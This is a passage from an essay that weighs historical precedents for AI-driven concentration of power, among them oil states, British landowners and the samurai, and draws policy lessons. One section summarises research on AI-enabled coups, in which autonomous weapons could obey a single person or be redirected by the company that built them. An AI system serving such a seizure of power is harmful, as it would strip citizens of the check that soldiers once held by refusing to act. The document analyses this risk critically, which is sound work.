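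The companies are also easier to control because there are so few of them. A regulator can examine four companies far more thoroughly than it could have examined Barbados's 181 largest slaveholders, and governments have broken up dominant firms before, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911.

### Soldiers, police and outside powers

Every owner in the earlier cases relied on other people to use force. Southern planters needed poorer white men for the slave patrols, and those men could ask for the vote in return. In classical Athens, another slave society, poorer citizens rowed the warships, and ancient critics of democracy saw this as the source of those citizens' power. Soldiers can also refuse to use force. In October 1989 East German security forces let about 70,000 protesters march through Leipzig, and the country's leader resigned nine days later.

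*AI-enabled coups*, a summary of research on how a small group could seize power, warns that robots and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers and might obey a single person. This difference from the historical cases strengthens the warning most, because nearly every past check on owners ultimately depended on people who could refuse to act.

No country yet has an army that can fight without people, and AI companies don't command armies. The danger comes from whoever controls a state's weapons, and that might be a president with no stake in any AI company. Ownership would matter if the company that built the weapons could also switch them off or redirect them.

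When local owners lost power, it was often because an outside government intervened. The federal army protected Black voters in the South, American officials imposed land reform on Japan, and the British Parliament abolished slavery in the colonies. In each case the outsiders had soldiers and money that the local owners didn't control. A small country that depended on American AI might ask the US government for help against an American company, but the US government would have its own interest in that company's success. No outside government is strong enough to intervene this way in the United States.

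This also strengthens the warning, though less than it first appears. Outside protection failed in the American South once the national government lost interest. Italy's elected government divided estates on its own, and Chile introduced a secret ballot without foreign pressure. Countries with working elections may not need outside help if they act before the owners control the government.

### Oil states

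Writers on AI often compare it with oil, because both can earn a great deal of money with few workers. A rentier state gets its revenue mainly from such income rather than from taxing its citizens. It can keep taxes low and hand out jobs and subsidies, which gives people less reason to demand a say in government. The ruler also has more money to spend on staying in power.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2013) reports that most studies find that oil helps dictatorships last. Since 1960, no authoritarian country with a high income from oil and gas has successfully become a democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disagrees, arguing that oil-rich and oil-poor countries differ in too many other ways to compare. It instead follows countries over long periods and finds no link between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian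 rule. In many of its calculations, resources were associated with more democracy.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced new contracts on the companies, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate.

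Andersen and Ross also object that we can't tell what oil did to a country from that country's history alone. Suppose oil countries' average democracy score rises from 20 to 30 while other countries' rises from 20 to 60. The oil countries have become more democratic, but oil may still have held them back.

Their estimate of how much oil income lowers democracy scores is shaky because it depends on when the change came. A rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowers a country's score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner say they think any curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They point out that oil producers in Latin America became democratic, and that oil may have helped some new democracies last.

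Andersen and Ross's findings suggest that oil protected rulers only once the state itself received the money. Today most of the profit from AI goes to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. The closest match to an oil state would be a dictatorship that owned its AI companies or funded itself by taxing them. Heavy taxes on AI could therefore strengthen a dictator, even though they might protect citizens in a democracy.

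This precedent is less worrying for established democracies. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that struck oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. Most of the oil countries became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when it found oil, and its national fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

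Even Norway still gets most of its public revenue from other sources, including taxes on wages. Ross describes a field experiment in Indonesia in which people prompted to think about taxes kept a closer watch on officials, while people prompted to think about a windfall did not. If AI profits replaced income tax, voters might also watch less closely how governments spent the money.

Some oil rulers treat their people well without giving them power. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but by 2010 child mortality in Oman had fallen to 9 per 1,000 births, from 159 in 1971, while in Equatorial Guinea it was still 109. Eibl and Hertog, in *From Rents to Welfare*, argue that oil rulers provide generous welfare when they fear subversion, as Oman's did in the 1960s and 1970s. If AI made subversion easy to detect, this reason for generosity would weaken.

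The oil effect may also be reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* follows 36 countries past their peak in production and finds that 15 years after the peak, democracy scores were about nine points above the earlier trend. This may not carry over to AI, because income from AI has no obvious point at which it would run out.

### The British aristocracy

The history of British landowners suggests that owning most of the capital at the start of a technological revolution doesn't guarantee owning most of it at the end. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and landowners had long dominated both houses of Parliament. But factories and railways grew much faster than farming, and cheap American grain then pushed down rents. In 1911 the House of Lords, where the great landowners sat, lost its power to veto most laws.

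Landowners could have bought shares in the new industries, and some did. But they couldn't tell in advance which ventures would succeed, and founders who grew a business from its own profits never needed their money. Modern investors have the same problem. A fund that tracks the stock market holds no shares in companies that haven't gone public.

Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, newcomers take a fifth of the new wealth, and existing owners divide the rest in proportion to what they hold. The families who owned everything at the start would have 90 percent of the wealth after one doubling, 81 percent after two and less than half after seven. Seven doublings take about 164 years at 3 percent annual growth and about 18 years at 30 percent. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, the old families could lose their dominance within a generation.

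The rise of British industrialists at the landlords' expense offers ordinary citizens little reassurance, because the industrialists were also rich. Workers gained the vote in the same decades partly because factories needed them, and an automated factory wouldn't. Today's AI companies are closer to the industrialists' position than to the landlords'. The precedent suggests that they might take power from older wealthy groups, as people worry they will, and might later lose it to somebody else.

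### Colonised peoples and samurai

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome is what colonialism did to Indigenous societies. Colonial governments took people's land and children and suppressed their rituals, livelihoods and political institutions. Many communities then lost skills they had practised for thousands of years, and found it hard to join the new economy or return to the old one.

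He expects AI to damage human skills in a similar way through a feedback loop. A student who learns that an AI system now beats 85 percent of competitive programmers has less reason to study programming. Fewer people then become good at it, so employers use more AI, and the next class of students has even less reason to learn. So far, though, most of the evidence he cites shows AI raising the productivity of customer support staff, doctors and programmers.

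Unlike plantation owners, settlers in much of North America and Australia wanted the land more than the labour of the people who lived on it, and that made them more dangerous to those people than employers. But Indigenous peoples also faced armed conquest and new diseases, and they had no vote in the states that ruled them. Citizens of a democracy facing automation would start with far more legal protection.

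Carvalho mentions the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors, as a milder example. After 1868 a new government built an army of conscripts with modern rifles, which made the samurai's main skill almost worthless. In 1876 it replaced their stipends with bonds, many of which soon lost much of their value, and in 1877 the conscripts defeated a large samurai rebellion. But former samurai also ran the new government, and those with connections benefited from the change. The rest lost their income just as they became unable to fight for it.

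### Whether early ownership would lock in

Some writers expect the first owners of powerful AI to keep their position indefinitely. Drago and Laine warn that today's power structures could become permanent, with no paths for social mobility. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Economists have never settled whether large pools of money earn better returns than small ones, because small investors sometimes know things that large ones miss. AI makes it easier to profit from information at scale, which favours the largest pools. Investors might then combine their money, hand decisions to a few people or AI agents, earn higher returns, and attract still more money.

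Past fortunes usually shrank when heirs divided or mismanaged them, or when someone founded a better company. Good AI systems could manage a fortune for generations without an able heir and quickly copy a rival's idea. A new founder would also have less advantage if anyone with enough money could buy the same talent.

Slaveholding families recovered after 1865, apparently through marriage and connections, which is another reason to expect lock-in. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, each of which people can convert into the others. People who lose only one kind to a law can therefore rebuild it from the rest. But the broader statistical evidence for effects lasting centuries is much less certain than it looked, so it can't support a claim that anything would last forever.

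The need to keep replacing AI hardware could prevent lock-in. Land lasts, whereas companies usually write off AI servers after about five or six years. An AI company that stopped buying chips would soon fall behind, so it depends continually on suppliers, lenders, power companies and permits. Governments could attach conditions to each of these. Rivals also get regular chances to catch up, if chip makers will sell to them.

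Voters could also tax the gains or change the rules. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They would keep that de jure power, but the tax systems and institutions they build now would have to survive a period when they have less leverage.

A falling labour share would not necessarily mean workers were worse off. Assuming competitive markets, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the labour share in 12 industrialised economies is above the level that would maximise wages, so technology that lowered it could raise pay. The paper adds that democratic governments could become unstable if workers own little of the capital. Workers could therefore grow richer for years while their bargaining power shrank, and have little reason to protest until it was gone.

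### Which policies the record supports

The historical evidence is strongest for protecting the ballot. Chilean landlords lost most of their hold over tenants' votes after the secret ballot, and Southern states that disfranchised Black men left them poorer and their children with fewer teachers. Together, these cases support secret voting and national enforcement that local interests can't block. With AI, a company that stored years of someone's conversations might guess their vote without seeing the ballot. If it also controlled their income, secrecy would protect them less. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

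The record also supports spreading ownership, with conditions. Land reform lasted best where limits on farm size stopped anyone from buying the land back. In Haiti, small farms lasted but gave their owners little influence over the state.

Company shares would give people less independence than land did. A family with a farm can grow food even if the government dislikes them, but a shareholder depends on directors to pay a dividend and on courts to enforce the claim. Small shareholders may also have no real vote, as in the structure Anthropic described when it filed to go public. Payments from a public fund also depend on officials. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and in 2016 the governor used a veto to cut the payment roughly in half.

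The historical cases also give good support for limiting private control of force. Roman generals could march on Rome partly because their soldiers relied on them for land, and Augustus ended that dependence by paying veterans from a public treasury. In the American South, counties with federal garrisons had fewer political murders. These cases suggest that no company or official should be able to command armed AI systems alone. Public ownership of the weapons isn't enough, because Augustus's reform used public money but still made the army loyal to an emperor.

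Competition policy has a more mixed record. Carvalho wants regulators to return to the aim of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, whose author compared monopolists to kings. He wants them to measure how much of the economy each person controls, as well as each company's share of its market. In his example, someone buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The buyer then controls companies worth $300 billion but has a claim on only about 30 percent of their profits. Governments have broken up such structures before, but landowners dominated many places where nobody had a monopoly.

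Carvalho also proposes choosing some legislators by lot, and suggests that rich countries outside the United States build their own AI systems. Athens chose most of its officials by lot, which made it hard to use money to influence who was chosen, though lobbyists could still approach officials afterwards. The estate economies provide no evidence on whether either idea would work.

A government can't learn from the historical cases which AI models are dangerous, how quickly companies should develop them or whether to pause. The cases also don't show how to run a democracy in which most voters live on income from capital they don't control. Kuwait may be the closest example. Oil pays for most of its government, and most citizens with jobs work for the state. Citizens elected a parliament that could question and remove ministers, until the emir suspended it in May 2024.
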